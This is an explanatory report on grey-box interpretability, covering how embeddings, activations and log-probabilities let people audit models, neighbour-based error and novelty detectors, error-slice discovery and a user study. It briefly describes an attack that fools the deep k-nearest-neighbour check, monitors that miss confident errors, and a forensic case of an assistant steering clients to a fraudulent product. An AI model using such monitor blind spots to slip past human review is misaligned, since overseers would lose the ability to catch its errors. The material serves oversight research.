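# Grey-box interpretability: overseeing a model through its inputs, outputs and intermediate representations

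## What is grey-box interpretability, and what does it expose?

Grey-box interpretability is a family of methods for understanding and checking a machine-learning model using some of the numbers it computes between input and output, without examining its weights. Other methods either use only the model's inputs and outputs or examine the whole model to work out its mechanism. Grey-box methods typically give users a handful of known examples that the model represents in nearly the same way as the current case, rather than a full account of the mechanism. Users can look at those examples before deciding whether to trust the output.

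The size of current models is one reason to want such a middle way. A large language model can have hundreds of billions of weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, and nobody can read a decision directly off them. Ownership is another reason. Dobriban (2025), in *Statistical Methods in Generative AI*, notes that the most powerful generative models run on their providers' own machines and that outsiders can only query them. Most current third-party evaluations also rely on queries and outputs alone, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a report on third-party assessment of leading AI companies.

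### One classifier, cut in two

An analyst can cut almost any model at a point between input and output and write it as two steps:

z = g(x)

y = h(z)

Here x is the input, g is the part of the model before the cut, and z is the list of numbers that g produces, an intermediate representation of x. People call z an embedding when they use it as coordinates to measure distances between inputs. The rest of the model, h, is the readout, which turns z into the output y.

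Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022), in *Won't You See My Neighbor*, built the two halves of an image classifier separately, which makes the cut between g and h easy to see. The classifier sorts photographs by whether they have to do with baseball. The team used 9,023 images, of which 4,750 were about baseball and most of the rest were about other sports. For g, they took a convolutional neural network, which processes an image in successive layers, pretrained on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. They removed its final ten layers, so that it turns any photograph into a list of 4,096 numbers. For h, they trained a random forest, a collection of decision trees whose votes are combined, on the lists for the baseball and non-baseball images. Together, g and h label more than 90% of images correctly.

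The weights of this classifier are the numbers that training on ImageNet set inside the network. They are the same for every photograph, and training the forest did not change them. The forest has no weights in the strict sense, but the questions and thresholds in its trees serve the same purpose. The network computes new activations for each photograph. Each layer computes its activations from those of the layer before, and the 4,096 numbers of the embedding are the activations of the last remaining layer.

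No entry in that list has a name. Glasgow and colleagues call the features uninterpretable, and nobody can point to one number as the one for bats or for grass. What the list does offer is geometry. The distance between two photographs x and x′ is

d(x, x′) = ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖,

the square root of the summed squared differences between their two lists. The neighbourhood of a photograph is the set of known examples at the smallest distance from it.

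In most classifiers the readout is part of the same network as everything before it. cleverhans' *How to know when machine learning does not know* (2019), a post on a machine-learning security blog, describes the usual arrangement: from the final representation the network computes one score per class, the logit, and the class with the largest logit becomes the label. The softmax function then turns the scores s into values that add up to one,

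p_k = exp(s_k) / Σ_j exp(s_j),

and the logarithm of p_k is the log-probability of class k. A language model does the same arithmetic with one class for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, and repeats it for each token it generates. These values look like degrees of confidence, but cleverhans warns against reading them that way, since an attacker who tampers with an image can often set how confidently the network misclassifies it. That is one motive for looking further in than the output.

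The two equations don't determine where to split the model. Near the input, z is almost a copy of the image, while just before the output it is almost the label. An analyst who reports on "the representation" has therefore already chosen a layer, and a different layer may give different neighbours.

### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

Terms such as "grey-box" come from security and software testing. A glossary entry of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines grey-box testing, also called *focused testing*, as a method that assumes some knowledge of the internal structure of the thing being tested. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) applied this vocabulary to audits of AI systems, and its definitions are the most necessary for later work on the subject.

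With black-box access, a person can design inputs, query the system and analyse the outputs. Grey-box access adds limited access to the inner workings. For neural networks Casper and colleagues mention input embeddings, the activations of inner neurons and sampling probabilities, and they stress that there are many shades of grey. White-box access is full access to the system, including its weights, activations and gradients (which give the effect on the output of a small change to any number inside the model), together with the ability to fine-tune it, that is, to train it further. Applied to the baseball classifier, the three definitions come to this:

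| Access | What the observer has for one photograph | What the observer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The photograph and its label | Send in other or altered photographs and compare the labels |
| Grey-box | The photograph, its label and the 4,096 numbers | Also find which photographs lie close by, or train a separate model on the numbers |
| White-box | All of these, every weight in the network and every rule in the forest | Also trace, alter or retrain any part |

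Suppose the classifier labels a photograph of a cricket match "baseball". An observer with black-box access can crop the picture or recolour the grass and see whether the label changes. An observer with grey-box access can also retrieve the labelled photographs whose embeddings lie nearest, and may find that they all show men in white on a mown field. That suggests what went wrong, but the observer still does not know which weights are responsible or how to repair them.

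To find a new photograph's neighbours, the observer needs its embedding and known examples to compare it with. If these are to be the examples the model trained on, someone has to give the observer training data. Casper and colleagues class access to training data separately, as outside-the-box access, along with access to documentation, source code and the results of internal tests. An observer without the training data can instead run a private collection of labelled photographs through g, but will learn nothing directly about what the model trained on.

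Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, the form of grey-box access closest to white-box. Outsiders can indirectly run any analysis they like on a model but cannot copy its parameters. This is a form of structured access, which lets outsiders run approved analyses without obtaining the model itself.

### Dix's techniques: leave the numbers opaque

The 4,096 numbers are of little use without some way to work with them. The computer scientist Alan Dix proposed one well before the recent interest in audits, in *An AIX Kitbag* (Dix, 2017), a discussion document on explaining machine learning. He suggested treating a model's internal representation as "an opaque feature vector". The analyst doesn't have to interpret any entry, and instead passes the list to another method whose results people can follow.

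Dix makes the same cut as above, writing f_low for g and f_high for h, and studies each side separately. On the upper side, the analyst trains a readable model to produce the outputs from the activations and replaces h with it. Dix compares the result with a doctor who worries about a patch of skin because it is dark and irregular. The doctor's rule is explicit, even if only examples can convey what "irregular" means. On the lower side, the analyst leaves h alone and looks for order in what g does by computing how similar the activations of every pair of examples are, then clustering the examples or laying them out on a map. In the medical case, this would produce sets of pictures of irregular patches and of dark ones, which would show what the terms in the doctor's rule mean.

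Both ideas apply to the baseball classifier. Its upper step already takes the 4,096 numbers as opaque features, but a forest of voting trees is very hard to read, and Khan, Nayebpour and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable AI*, list random forests among black-box approaches. Rebuilding the step in Dix's sense would mean training a single short decision tree on the same numbers. That tree would be a second model, and it would explain the forest only on the photographs where the two agree. For the lower step, Glasgow and colleagues made a map using t-SNE, a method that reduces long lists of numbers to two coordinates while trying to keep similar items close together, and picked each image's neighbours by distance on the map. Going from 4,096 dimensions to two loses information, so the nearest photograph on the map may not be the nearest in the full embedding.

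Dix lists three more techniques. In sensitivity analysis, the analyst changes a weight or an activation and checks whether the output changes. In a triad comparison, the analyst takes two inputs from one class and a third from another, then searches for activations that agree for the first two but differ for the third. This automates an interview technique for drawing out what human experts know. Finally, the analyst can run the model in reverse, searching for inputs that would produce a chosen activation, because a fuzzy quality may be hard to state as a rule but obvious from examples. Dix also applies the two-step description unchanged to models with memory by counting the stored state as part of the input.

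Some of these techniques need more than grey-box access as Casper and colleagues define it. Disturbing weights requires access to them, and the reverse search in a neural network normally uses gradients. The definitions differ because Dix sorts techniques by what the analyst leaves unexplained, while Casper and colleagues sort by what an observer can reach. Someone with access to every weight can therefore still use a grey-box technique in Dix's sense by not looking inside g. Dix adds that most techniques are hybrids.

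### A disputed border

Writers who classify methods by access still disagree about what counts as grey-box, mainly over activations. Casper and colleagues include activations in their definition of grey-box access, but their table of the techniques each kind of access permits rules out mechanistic interpretability under grey-box. (Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to trace which computations inside a model produce its behaviour.) They partly resolve the conflict in the caption, where they explain that the grey-box column illustrates one common case, in which the auditor gets sampling probabilities. Still, a reader who saw only the table would conclude that activations belong to white-box work.

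*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), a study of auditing techniques for information that a language model withholds, classifies methods that use activations as white-box. One of these methods, "fuzzing", interferes with the computation by adding random noise to the activations, and the auditor then examines the altered responses. Another compares activations with the model's own token embeddings. This comparison only reads from the computation, but the token embeddings are part of the weights, so an observer given only activations could not carry it out.

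In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) count access to activations, logits and log-probabilities as grey-box. They also include fine-tuning on an evaluator's own data, which Casper and colleagues had reserved for white-box access. Stephen Casper is an author of both papers. In the newer scheme, an evaluator has white-box access once they can change internal states or choose the loss function, the quantity that training minimises.

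Some narrower definitions of grey-box access cover only information from the output layer. Dobriban calls access grey-box when the provider returns, for example, an output's probability along with the output. *Diff Mining* (2026) presents a method for finding out what a fine-tuned language model learned by comparing its next-token scores with those of the model it started from. The paper classes the simplest version as grey-box because it needs those scores and no other internals. The method uses only the ranking of the tokens, so log-probabilities work as well as logits, and some commercial providers already return them for the top few tokens. If a provider returns them for only five tokens, the two models' lists may share few or no tokens, which would make the comparison difficult.

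Security researchers classify attackers by what they know, and their grey-box category is even broader. NIST's (2025) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning counts as grey-box both an attacker who knows a model's architecture but not its parameters and one who knows the model and all its parameters but not the training data. Casper and colleagues would classify the second attacker's access as white-box.

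The meaning of "grey-box" that differs most from the one used here comes from incident investigation. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) ask what an investigator can collect, preserve, analyse and report after an AI system has done harm. Their running example is a financial firm whose AI assistant begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product. The company that supplies the model has white-box access to the weights, training data and training pipeline, while an outside regulator has black-box access. The firm has grey-box access because it holds the deployment logs, the prompts, the documents the assistant could retrieve and the record of its tool calls. It can check whether someone planted a false document in the retrieval store, or replay the incident on the components it controls. But it cannot obtain any of the model's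 internals, including its activations, so in this report's terms it has black-box access to the model, with excellent records of everything around it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe their categories as idealised and use them as a coarse shorthand.

Two older meanings of the phrase have little to do with access. In engineering and statistics, a grey-box model combines partial theory with data. The engineer writes down the known physical equations and estimates the unknown quantities from measurements. In explainable AI, the phrase can mean a hybrid of a readable and an unreadable model, such as the transparent classifier on top of an image-segmentation network in *Greybox XAI* (2022). Khan and colleagues use the phrase in this sense, but they also apply it to LIME, which explains single predictions and, by their own account, does not depend on a model's internals.

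In the rest of this report, black-box access means being able to send inputs to a model and see its outputs, and nothing more. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as embeddings, activations or log-probabilities, but not the weights. White-box access is full access, including weights and gradients, with the ability to change the model. Many experiments on representations come from researchers who had the whole model on their own machines. Their results are relevant to grey-box interpretability if the same analysis would have worked with only the information that grey-box access provides. This is true of probes, which are small classifiers that predict some property from activations, but not of fuzzing.

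### The argument in four steps

The case for exposing representations, and stopping there, runs as follows.

1. Representations carry what the model treats as similar. Inputs whose embeddings lie close together tend to get the same output.
2. Errors leave traces in the representations. An input that the model gets wrong often lies in a telling place, among examples of another class or far from every known example.
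3. People can read those traces. Someone who sees an input's neighbours, or another simple display of its representation, judges better whether the output is right.
4. Therefore partial transparency can support oversight: people can catch some of a model's errors without its weights and without an account of its mechanism.

The conclusion depends on all three premises, and the following sections test each one in image classifiers, experiments with people and language models.

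Part of the first premise follows from the split into g and h. The readout has no source of information about x other than z, so two photographs with identical embeddings must get the same label, however different they look to a person. For embeddings that are merely close, the guarantee depends on h. If h is a smooth function with numerical scores as its output, there is a constant L such that

‖h(z) − h(z′)‖ ≤ L ‖z − z′‖,

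and a small distance between embeddings permits only a small difference in scores. When L is large the bound promises little. A random forest has no such bound, because its votes jump at thresholds, and two near neighbours can fall on opposite sides of one. Distance can mislead in the other direction too. It gives all 4,096 numbers equal standing, while the readout may use only a few of them, so two photographs may lie far apart for reasons that have no bearing on the label.

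No such derivation exists for the other two premises. If g places the cricket photograph squarely among the baseball photographs, its neighbours all agree with the wrong label, and an automatic check for disagreement among neighbours would pass it. Only a person who can see that the photograph shows cricket and its neighbours do not could catch the error. People cannot make that comparison when they cannot judge the input for themselves.

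## How can an input's neighbours warn that a prediction is wrong?

Anyone who has the embeddings and a stock of labelled examples can check in five steps whether a new input lies among examples of another class or far from all of them:

1. Run every labelled example through g and store its embedding with its label.
2. Run the new input through g to get its embedding, and on through h to get the predicted label.
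3. Find the k stored embeddings closest to the new one.
4. Count how many of those k examples carry the predicted label.
5. Record how far away they are.

The labels in step 1 have to come from people or some other trusted record. If an analyst used the model's own predictions instead, the neighbours' labels would tend to repeat the model's mistakes and agree with a wrong answer.

### Measuring closeness and agreement

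The distance between photographs in the baseball example was the Euclidean distance between their embeddings, d_E = ‖z − z′‖. The other common measure is the cosine distance,

d_C = 1 − (z · z′) / (‖z‖ ‖z′‖).

The cosine distance depends only on the direction of the two lists and not on their length. The lists (3, 4) and (6, 8) are 5 apart by the Euclidean measure, but their cosine distance is 0. If the analyst first scales every embedding to length one, then d_E² = 2 d_C, and both measures put the neighbours in the same order. (Different distances can otherwise give different neighbours, a problem that belongs with the other limits of representations.)

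Label agreement is the share of the k neighbours that carry the predicted label ŷ:

A_k(x) = (1/k) Σ_i 1[y_i = ŷ(x)].

Here y_i is the label of the i-th neighbour, and the bracket is 1 if the two labels match and 0 otherwise. *NObSP* (2026), a paper on splitting a network's output into contributions from its parts, defines the same quantity as "neighborhood class purity". With C classes, it treats a value near 1/C as a sign that the input lies in a highly ambiguous region. This comparison suits classes of similar size. If 95% of the stored examples share one label, five examples drawn at random will all have that label about 77% of the time, so full agreement on it is weak evidence for the prediction.

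The usual distance score is r_k(x), the distance from an input x to its k-th nearest neighbour. The number has no meaning by itself, so the analyst computes r_k for a set of ordinary inputs and picks a threshold that, say, 95% of them fall below. The check flags any new input that scores above the threshold as unfamiliar, which will include about 5% of ordinary inputs.

The choice of k, the number of neighbours, depends on who will use the result. A person can look through five photographs in a few seconds, but not 75. With k = 5, agreement can take only six values, which makes it a coarse score, and automatic methods often use 50 neighbours or more.

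### Three invented cases

As an example with invented figures, suppose the baseball classifier labels three photographs "baseball", each with 93% confidence. The embeddings have length one, k is 5, and 95% of ordinary photographs have their fifth-nearest neighbour within a distance of 0.50.

| Photograph | Neighbours labelled "baseball" | Distance to the fifth | Alarm | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
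| A football crowd in a stadium | 2 of 5 | 0.31 | Low agreement | Wrong |
| A pencil drawing of a pitcher | 5 of 5 | 0.88 | Large distance | Right |
| A cricket match | 5 of 5 | 0.30 | None | Wrong |

The football crowd has close neighbours, three of which also show football crowds. The stored labels contradict the prediction, and a reviewer can see why by looking at the five photographs. Low agreement doesn't prove an error, though, because much of what the distance measures may not affect the readout.

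All the drawing's neighbours support the prediction, but they are photographs of real games and are far from the drawing. The prediction happens to be right, although the drawing is outside the range of the classifier's examples.

The cricket match raises no alarm because every score computed from its embedding inherits g's mistake. *NObSP* reports a real case of this kind, in which a classifier labelled a picket fence "space heater" with 90% confidence. The method retrieved four neighbours by comparing how much each part of the embedding contributed to the predicted class, and all four were space heaters, whose grilles resemble fence slats. A search on the plain activations would have given a warning, because the neighbours it returned included two actual picket fences.

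### Checking every layer

An embedding taken just before the readout shows only the end of the computation. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) proposed searching for neighbours at every layer. Papernot and McDaniel reasoned that a misclassified image starts out in its true class, so some layer must have moved it towards the wrong one. Its neighbours in earlier layers may therefore still have the right label.

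Their method collects the k nearest training examples at each layer and counts, for each possible label j, all the neighbours that carry some other label:

α(x, j) = Σ_λ (number of neighbours at layer λ whose label is not j).

They call this count nonconformity. To find out whether a count is high, the method needs labelled examples that played no part in training. It computes α for each of these calibration examples with its true label, and then the share of them whose count is at least as high as that of the new input:

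p_j(x) = (number of calibration examples with nonconformity ≥ α(x, j)) / (number of calibration examples).

The method predicts the label with the largest p_j, and that value is the prediction's credibility. In an invented example, a network has four layers and k is 75, which gives 300 neighbours. If 90 of them contradict the label "baseball", and 30 of 750 calibration images have 90 or more contradicting neighbours, the credibility of "baseball" is 30/750, or 4%. If 12 neighbours contradicted the label instead, its credibility might be 80%.

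Papernot and McDaniel tested the method with k = 75 on handwritten digits, house numbers from street photographs and traffic signs. Its accuracy was within 0.3 percentage points of the original networks' accuracy. They then gave the digit network images of letters, which it could not classify correctly. Mean credibility was 6%, while mean softmax confidence was 33%. For digits rotated by 45 degrees, the figures were 9% and 31%. For the house-number network, they were 15% and 52% on photographs of animals and objects, and 18% and 33% on rotated house numbers.

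These averages exaggerate the gap between the two scores, because softmax confidence is almost always above 80% on ordinary test images, whereas credibility is spread over more of the range. Low average credibility on strange inputs also doesn't show that credibility detects errors on ordinary inputs better than confidence does.

Comparing neighbours in the network's layers helped against some deliberate attacks. On digits altered by a well-known attack, the network's accuracy fell to 0.7%, but the neighbour method recovered the right label for 94.4%. Against another attack it recovered only 16.8%. Papernot and McDaniel also designed an attack on the method itself, which pushes an image's representation in an early layer towards that of an image from another class. It succeeded on 70% of house numbers, though many of the altered images looked ambiguous or like the wrong digit to people too.

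The same paper gives an early example of using neighbours to explain a prediction. A network trained on ImageNet labelled a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football "basketball". The ten nearest training images in that class showed basketball players, often with the ball in the air near the top of the picture. When the researchers cropped out the ball, the label changed to "racket" and the nearest images showed tennis players in white on green lawns. These neighbours could suggest what the prediction was based on, but their labels could never contradict it, because the search covered only training images of the predicted class.

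### A ratio of two distances

Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, replaced the count of labels with a comparison of distances. Their Trust Score is

ξ(x) = (distance to the nearest class other than the predicted one) / (distance to the predicted class).

A score below 1 means that the input is closer to another class than to the one the model predicted. A single mislabelled or unusual example could distort either distance, so the method first removes from each class the fraction of examples in its sparsest regions.

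In the invented cases, suppose the football crowd's nearest football photograph is 0.21 away and its nearest baseball photograph is 0.24 away. The Trust Score is 0.21/0.24, or about 0.88, which is a warning. If the cricket match has a baseball photograph at 0.22 and no photograph from another class closer than 0.44, its score is 2, which looks safe. If the drawing is 0.80 from baseball and 0.88 from the other class, its score is 1.1. Both of the drawing's distances are large, but their ratio doesn't show this, so the Trust Score alone doesn't mark an input as unfamiliar.

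Jiang and colleagues prove that, under assumptions about how the classes are distributed, a classifier probably disagrees with the best possible classifier for that data when the score is very low, and probably agrees with it when the score is very high. This is weaker than detecting errors, because even the best possible classifier makes mistakes where two classes overlap, and the score cannot reveal them.

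On five benchmark datasets with fairly few features, the Trust Score identified right and wrong predictions better than the models' own confidence did, for neural networks, random forests and logistic regression. The advantage shrank as the team trained a network to higher accuracy. On larger image collections, including CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), the score gave little or no improvement, and the team calls the result on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, essentially negative. The method can also measure distances between raw inputs instead of embeddings, and then it needs only black-box access and labelled data.

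### Unfamiliar inputs, which may still get the right answer

*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) describes a detector that does not use labels. It computes the distance r_k using the embedding just before the readout, and flags an input if r_k exceeds a threshold set on familiar data. Earlier detectors relied on the assumption that each class's embeddings follow a bell-shaped distribution, which the team's statistical test rejected.

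Scaling the embeddings to length one cut the detector's rate of missed unfamiliar images by about 61 percentage points in one comparison. Familiar images tend to produce embeddings of greater magnitude than unfamiliar ones, so without scaling, familiar images can lie far from each other for that reason alone. Approximate search software finds neighbours in milliseconds even with billions of stored images, and a random 1% of the ImageNet training set worked about as well as the whole.

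Sun and colleagues report how many unfamiliar images the distance check misses when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, it missed an average of 29% across five collections of unfamiliar images, compared with 58% for softmax confidence. On ImageNet, the averages were 55% and 67%. Nearly all of the ImageNet improvement came from pictures of textures, of which the distance check missed 11% and the confidence check 68%. The distance check did slightly worse than confidence on the nature photographs and one of the two sets of scenes. Training the network to place images of the same class close together in the embedding space lowered the ImageNet average to 38%, but only someone who can train the model can do this.

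None of these figures measures how often the model's predictions were wrong. The unfamiliar images came from categories outside the model's list of labels, so any answer would have been wrong. In use, many unfamiliar inputs are ordinary things in an unusual form, like the drawing of the pitcher. In *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems*, Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025) distinguish a shift in the inputs alone, which leaves the old labels valid, from a shift that changes the labels or adds new ones. A robust model should handle the first kind, and a detector that flags it will produce many false alarms. They conclude that an alert about a novel input can't determine what the novelty will lead to, and they propose giving a human operator information about the system's internal operations along with the alert.

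Models also make many errors on familiar inputs. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 and tested it on 10,000 images from the same collection. It made 708 errors, and in 133 of them it mistook a dog for a cat or a cat for a dog. The model had seen both animals in training, but they were hard to tell apart.

### Do neighbours beat the model's own confidence?

The alternative to these neighbour scores is the softmax confidence of the predicted label. It also requires grey-box access, but a provider can return one number per answer far more easily than an embedding and a library of examples. As a warning, a neighbour score is worth the extra trouble only if it detects errors that confidence misses.

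Comparisons usually report the AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen error as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct answer. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score gives 1. In Gogulapati's test, confidence reached 0.923 and distance only 0.822. A formula that combined distance with confidence and a related measure of uncertainty reached 0.881, so adding distance made error detection worse than using confidence alone. The test measured distance to the average embedding of the predicted class, not to individual neighbours, and used a single training run on one dataset.

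Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, made a much larger comparison. They tested how well 20 scores, including neighbour methods, could rank the errors of classifiers trained on ImageNet. The test images were photographs with added blur or noise, naturally difficult photographs, and artistic renditions. The AUROCs below are averages over 77 such test sets for three of the classifiers.

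| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.8537 | 0.8531 | 0.8318 |
| Trust Score | 0.8262 | 0.8357 | 0.8073 |
| Distance to the k-th neighbour, as in Sun and colleagues | 0.4939 | 0.5251 | 0.6837 |
| Shin and Kim's combination | 0.8545 | 0.8576 | 0.8406 |

The plain distance to the k-th neighbour, which does well at spotting unfamiliar images, was no better than guessing at spotting errors on ViT-B/16. The Trust Score performed much closer to confidence but was still worse on all three. Similarly, *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reviews the field and finds that elaborate scores rarely outperform simple ones at detecting failures, and that scores based on embeddings are designed more for detecting unfamiliar inputs than errors.

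Shin and Kim explain that this result arises because training pushes the differences between classes into the embedding directions that the readout uses, and confidence already reflects them. When they restricted a distance score to examples of the predicted class, its AUROC rose by 5.6 percentage points, but only about 0.2 points of that gain remained once they combined the score with confidence.

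Their own method looks for what confidence leaves out. It removes the 512 directions in which the embeddings vary most and keeps the remainder. In that remainder it measures the distance to the 100th nearest training example of the predicted class, counting only examples that the model had classified correctly. It then converts the distance and the confidence into percentiles, s_r and s_m, and combines them as

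S = w ln s_m + (1 − w) ln s_r.

The best weight w on confidence ranged from 0.70 for the classifier with the least reliable confidence to 0.95 for the one with the most reliable. Across five classifiers and 385 test sets, the combination matched or beat confidence alone in 382 by Shin and Kim's main measure. The gains in the table are small, from 0.0008 to 0.0088, and largest where confidence was least reliable. Shin and Kim also state that the method cannot detect a confident error on an input that looks typical of the wrong class, as the invented cricket match does.

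Distances between embeddings carry some information about errors, but in well-trained image classifiers the model's confidence already provides most of it. Neighbours can slightly improve an automatic alarm based on confidence, but they are a poor replacement for it. Unlike a confidence percentage, they also give a reviewer examples to inspect, though whether that helps has to be tested in experiments with people.

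### What an alarm is worth to a reviewer

An AUROC doesn't measure how much work an alarm will create for a reviewer or how many errors it will miss, so these have to be counted. Suppose a model handles 1,000 cases and gets 100 of them wrong. If an alarm flags 150 cases and 60 of these are errors, the reviewer has 150 cases to check and the alarm misses 40 errors.

| | Wrong | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
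| Flagged | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 810 | 850 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The alarm's precision, the share of flagged cases that are errors, is 60/150, or 40%. Its recall, the share of all errors that it flags, is 60/100, or 60%. A reviewer who picked 150 cases at random would expect to find 15 errors, so the alarm flags four times as many in the same number of cases. If the reviewer recognises every flagged error, 40 errors remain, all among the 850 cases that nobody checks. The error rate in those cases is 4.7%, roughly half the model's original 10%. A reviewer who recognises only two thirds of the flagged errors corrects 40 and leaves 60 of the original 100.

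Gogulapati's results show nearly the same proportions in a real classifier. Reviewing the 1,000 least confident of the 10,000 predictions would catch 425 of the 708 errors, a precision of 42.5% and a recall of 60%. Longer reviews catch more, with falling returns:

| Predictions reviewed, out of 10,000 | Errors caught, ranked by confidence | Errors caught, ranked by distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 425 | 247 |
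| 2,000 | 610 | 439 |
| 3,000 | 665 | 551 |

When predictions are reviewed in order of confidence, the third thousand contains only 55 errors. The right threshold for stopping therefore depends on how much work it takes to check more predictions and how much harm a missed error would do. A reviewer of holiday photographs could stop after the first thousand, while someone checking medical images might have to go on well past the third.

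### Finding groups of errors

Many errors have a common cause, which reviewing flagged cases one by one does not address. If the baseball classifier often fails on games under floodlights, knowing that is more useful to its developer than correcting forty photographs individually. Similar inputs lie close together in an embedding space, so errors with a common cause may form a cluster there.

Researchers call such a group an error slice. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines it as a subset of the data on which the model's average loss ℓ exceeds its average over all data by more than a chosen margin ε,

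E[ℓ | slice] > E[ℓ] + ε,

and whose members are alike enough for a person to interpret. The search needs labelled data that the model did not train on. Deep networks fit their training data almost perfectly, so the few mistakes left there say little about mistakes on new inputs.

*VISLIX* (2025), a tool for checking vision models, reduces the embeddings of a model's false alarms and missed objects to ten dimensions, then finds dense regions with a clustering algorithm that doesn't need the number of clusters in advance. It then adds the correct detections close to each cluster and computes precision and recall for the whole group. A cluster of errors alone can mislead because it doesn't give an error rate. Thirty errors on floodlit games point to a weakness if the data contain 60 such games, an error rate of 50%, but if there are 600, the rate is 5%, which is better than the invented model's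 average.

The embeddings can come from a model other than the one under examination. *HiBug2* (2025) describes one method, Spotlight, that searches the examined model's own embedding space for areas with many failures, and others that use CLIP, a separate model that represents images and text in a shared space. With embeddings from another model, black-box access is enough, because the analyst needs only the inputs, the examined model's outputs and the true labels. But clusters based on CLIP reflect which inputs CLIP represents as similar, and the examined model may represent them differently.

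*Domino* (2022) tests a CLIP-style method that groups images with similar embeddings and similar combinations of true label and prediction, then describes each group in words. The evaluation used models with known weaknesses so that the researchers could check the groups against them. The method correctly identified 36% of 1,235 error slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods.

Later evaluations commonly score such methods by precision at 10. In *CB-SLICE* (2026), the evaluator takes the ten images that most clearly belong to each discovered group, counts how many belong to a known error slice, and matches each known slice with the group that fits it best. *GH-ESD* (2025) argues for precision over recall because a method may split one known slice into two groups or merge two slices into one, and recall then depends heavily on how the evaluator matches them. A high score therefore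 means that a group's most typical members belong to the known slice, though the group may still miss other errors of that kind.

People can also give a cluster too broad a name. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) cites earlier findings that a model which does badly on a discovered group often does no worse than usual on the full concept that the group seems to represent. For instance, a cluster of failures might consist of floodlit games, while the classifier does quite well on floodlit games in general and fails only on those photographed from high in the stands. The paper therefore treats clusters as a source of hypotheses. To test one, its tool collects all the examples that fit a written description, such as "games played under floodlights", and the developer measures the error rate on that set.

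## Do people catch more errors when they see the neighbours?

Glasgow and colleagues recruited 149 people online and showed them 60 photographs in three blocks of 20. For each photograph, participants said whether it had to do with baseball, predicted whether the baseball classifier would label it "baseball", and rated their confidence. They then learned whether the classifier had labelled it "baseball". One group saw only the photographs. In the second and third blocks, the other group also saw each photograph's four nearest neighbours on the team's two-dimensional map. The table gives the average number of correct predictions out of 20.

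| Block | Group without neighbours | Group with neighbours in blocks 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 | 12.3 |
| 2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| 3 | 12.8 | 14.3 |

The groups did about equally well in block 1, when neither saw neighbours. By block 3, the group that saw neighbours was ahead by 1.5 photographs, a gap very unlikely to arise by chance (p < 0.0001).

However, someone who always expected the classifier to be right would do almost as well as people who saw neighbours. The classifier labelled 14 of the 20 photographs in each block correctly, so that person would score 14 without knowing anything about the classifier. People with neighbours beat that score by 0.3 photographs in the last block. People without neighbours never reached it, mainly because they doubted more correct answers than they foresaw errors. Neighbours may therefore have helped partly by making people doubt fewer correct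 answers.

The totals also don't show how many errors each person foresaw, which matters for oversight. A person who expects no errors scores 14 and misses all six. A person who foresees four of the six, but wrongly doubts four of the 14 correct answers, also scores 14. The photographs were also unusual, because Glasgow and colleagues chose them so that the classifier erred on 30%, compared with less than 10% of the whole collection, and so that neighbours often came from the other class.

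Results for single photographs suggest that people treated the neighbours as votes. Those who saw the neighbours did better than the other group when most of them belonged to the class the classifier chose, and worse when few did. Counting votes works for a case like the invented cricket match, where four baseball photographs next to an obvious game of cricket suggest that the classifier will label it "baseball". It fails for the football crowd, whose neighbours mostly show football although the classifier labels it "baseball". Participants in this experiment had to guess the classifier's output, but a reviewer who sees both the output and the neighbours could in principle catch both errors.

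Reviewers rely on their own view of the photograph to catch the cricket error, and seeing the neighbours seems to have made that view less accurate. In block 1, the people who would later see neighbours correctly judged whether a photograph showed baseball 98.9% of the time. With neighbours on the screen, this fell to 92.4% in their second block and 93.4% in their third, or roughly one extra mistake in every 20 photographs. The other group stayed at about 98%. On two photographs, only 73% and 56% of those who saw neighbours gave the right answer, compared with 99% of those who did not. Glasgow and colleagues suggest that these people had begun to see the images as the classifier does, and call the people "mechanomorphized".

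People who saw the neighbours were also slightly less confident in their predictions, at 4.75 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.89 for those who didn't, and they were right more often at any given level of confidence. The statistical test for the difference in confidence treats nearly 6,000 answers from 149 people as independent, which makes this small difference look more certain than it is.

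### Predicting, judging and deciding

Experiments of this kind measure three different things, and reports on them often run the three together:

- **Predicting:** can people say what the model will answer?
- **Judging:** once they have the answer, can they tell whether it is right?
- **Deciding:** is their own final answer better than it would have been without help?

Glasgow and colleagues measured how well people predict a model's answers. In their task, this is close to judging whether the answers are right, because there are only two labels and nearly everyone can recognise baseball, so a person who foresees the answer also knows whether it will be wrong. But with medical images, someone may correctly predict that a model will call a mole cancerous without knowing whether it is. Judging an answer also differs from making the final decision, since a doctor can doubt a diagnosis without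 having a better one. And final decisions can improve without anyone noticing an error, because people copy a model that is usually right.

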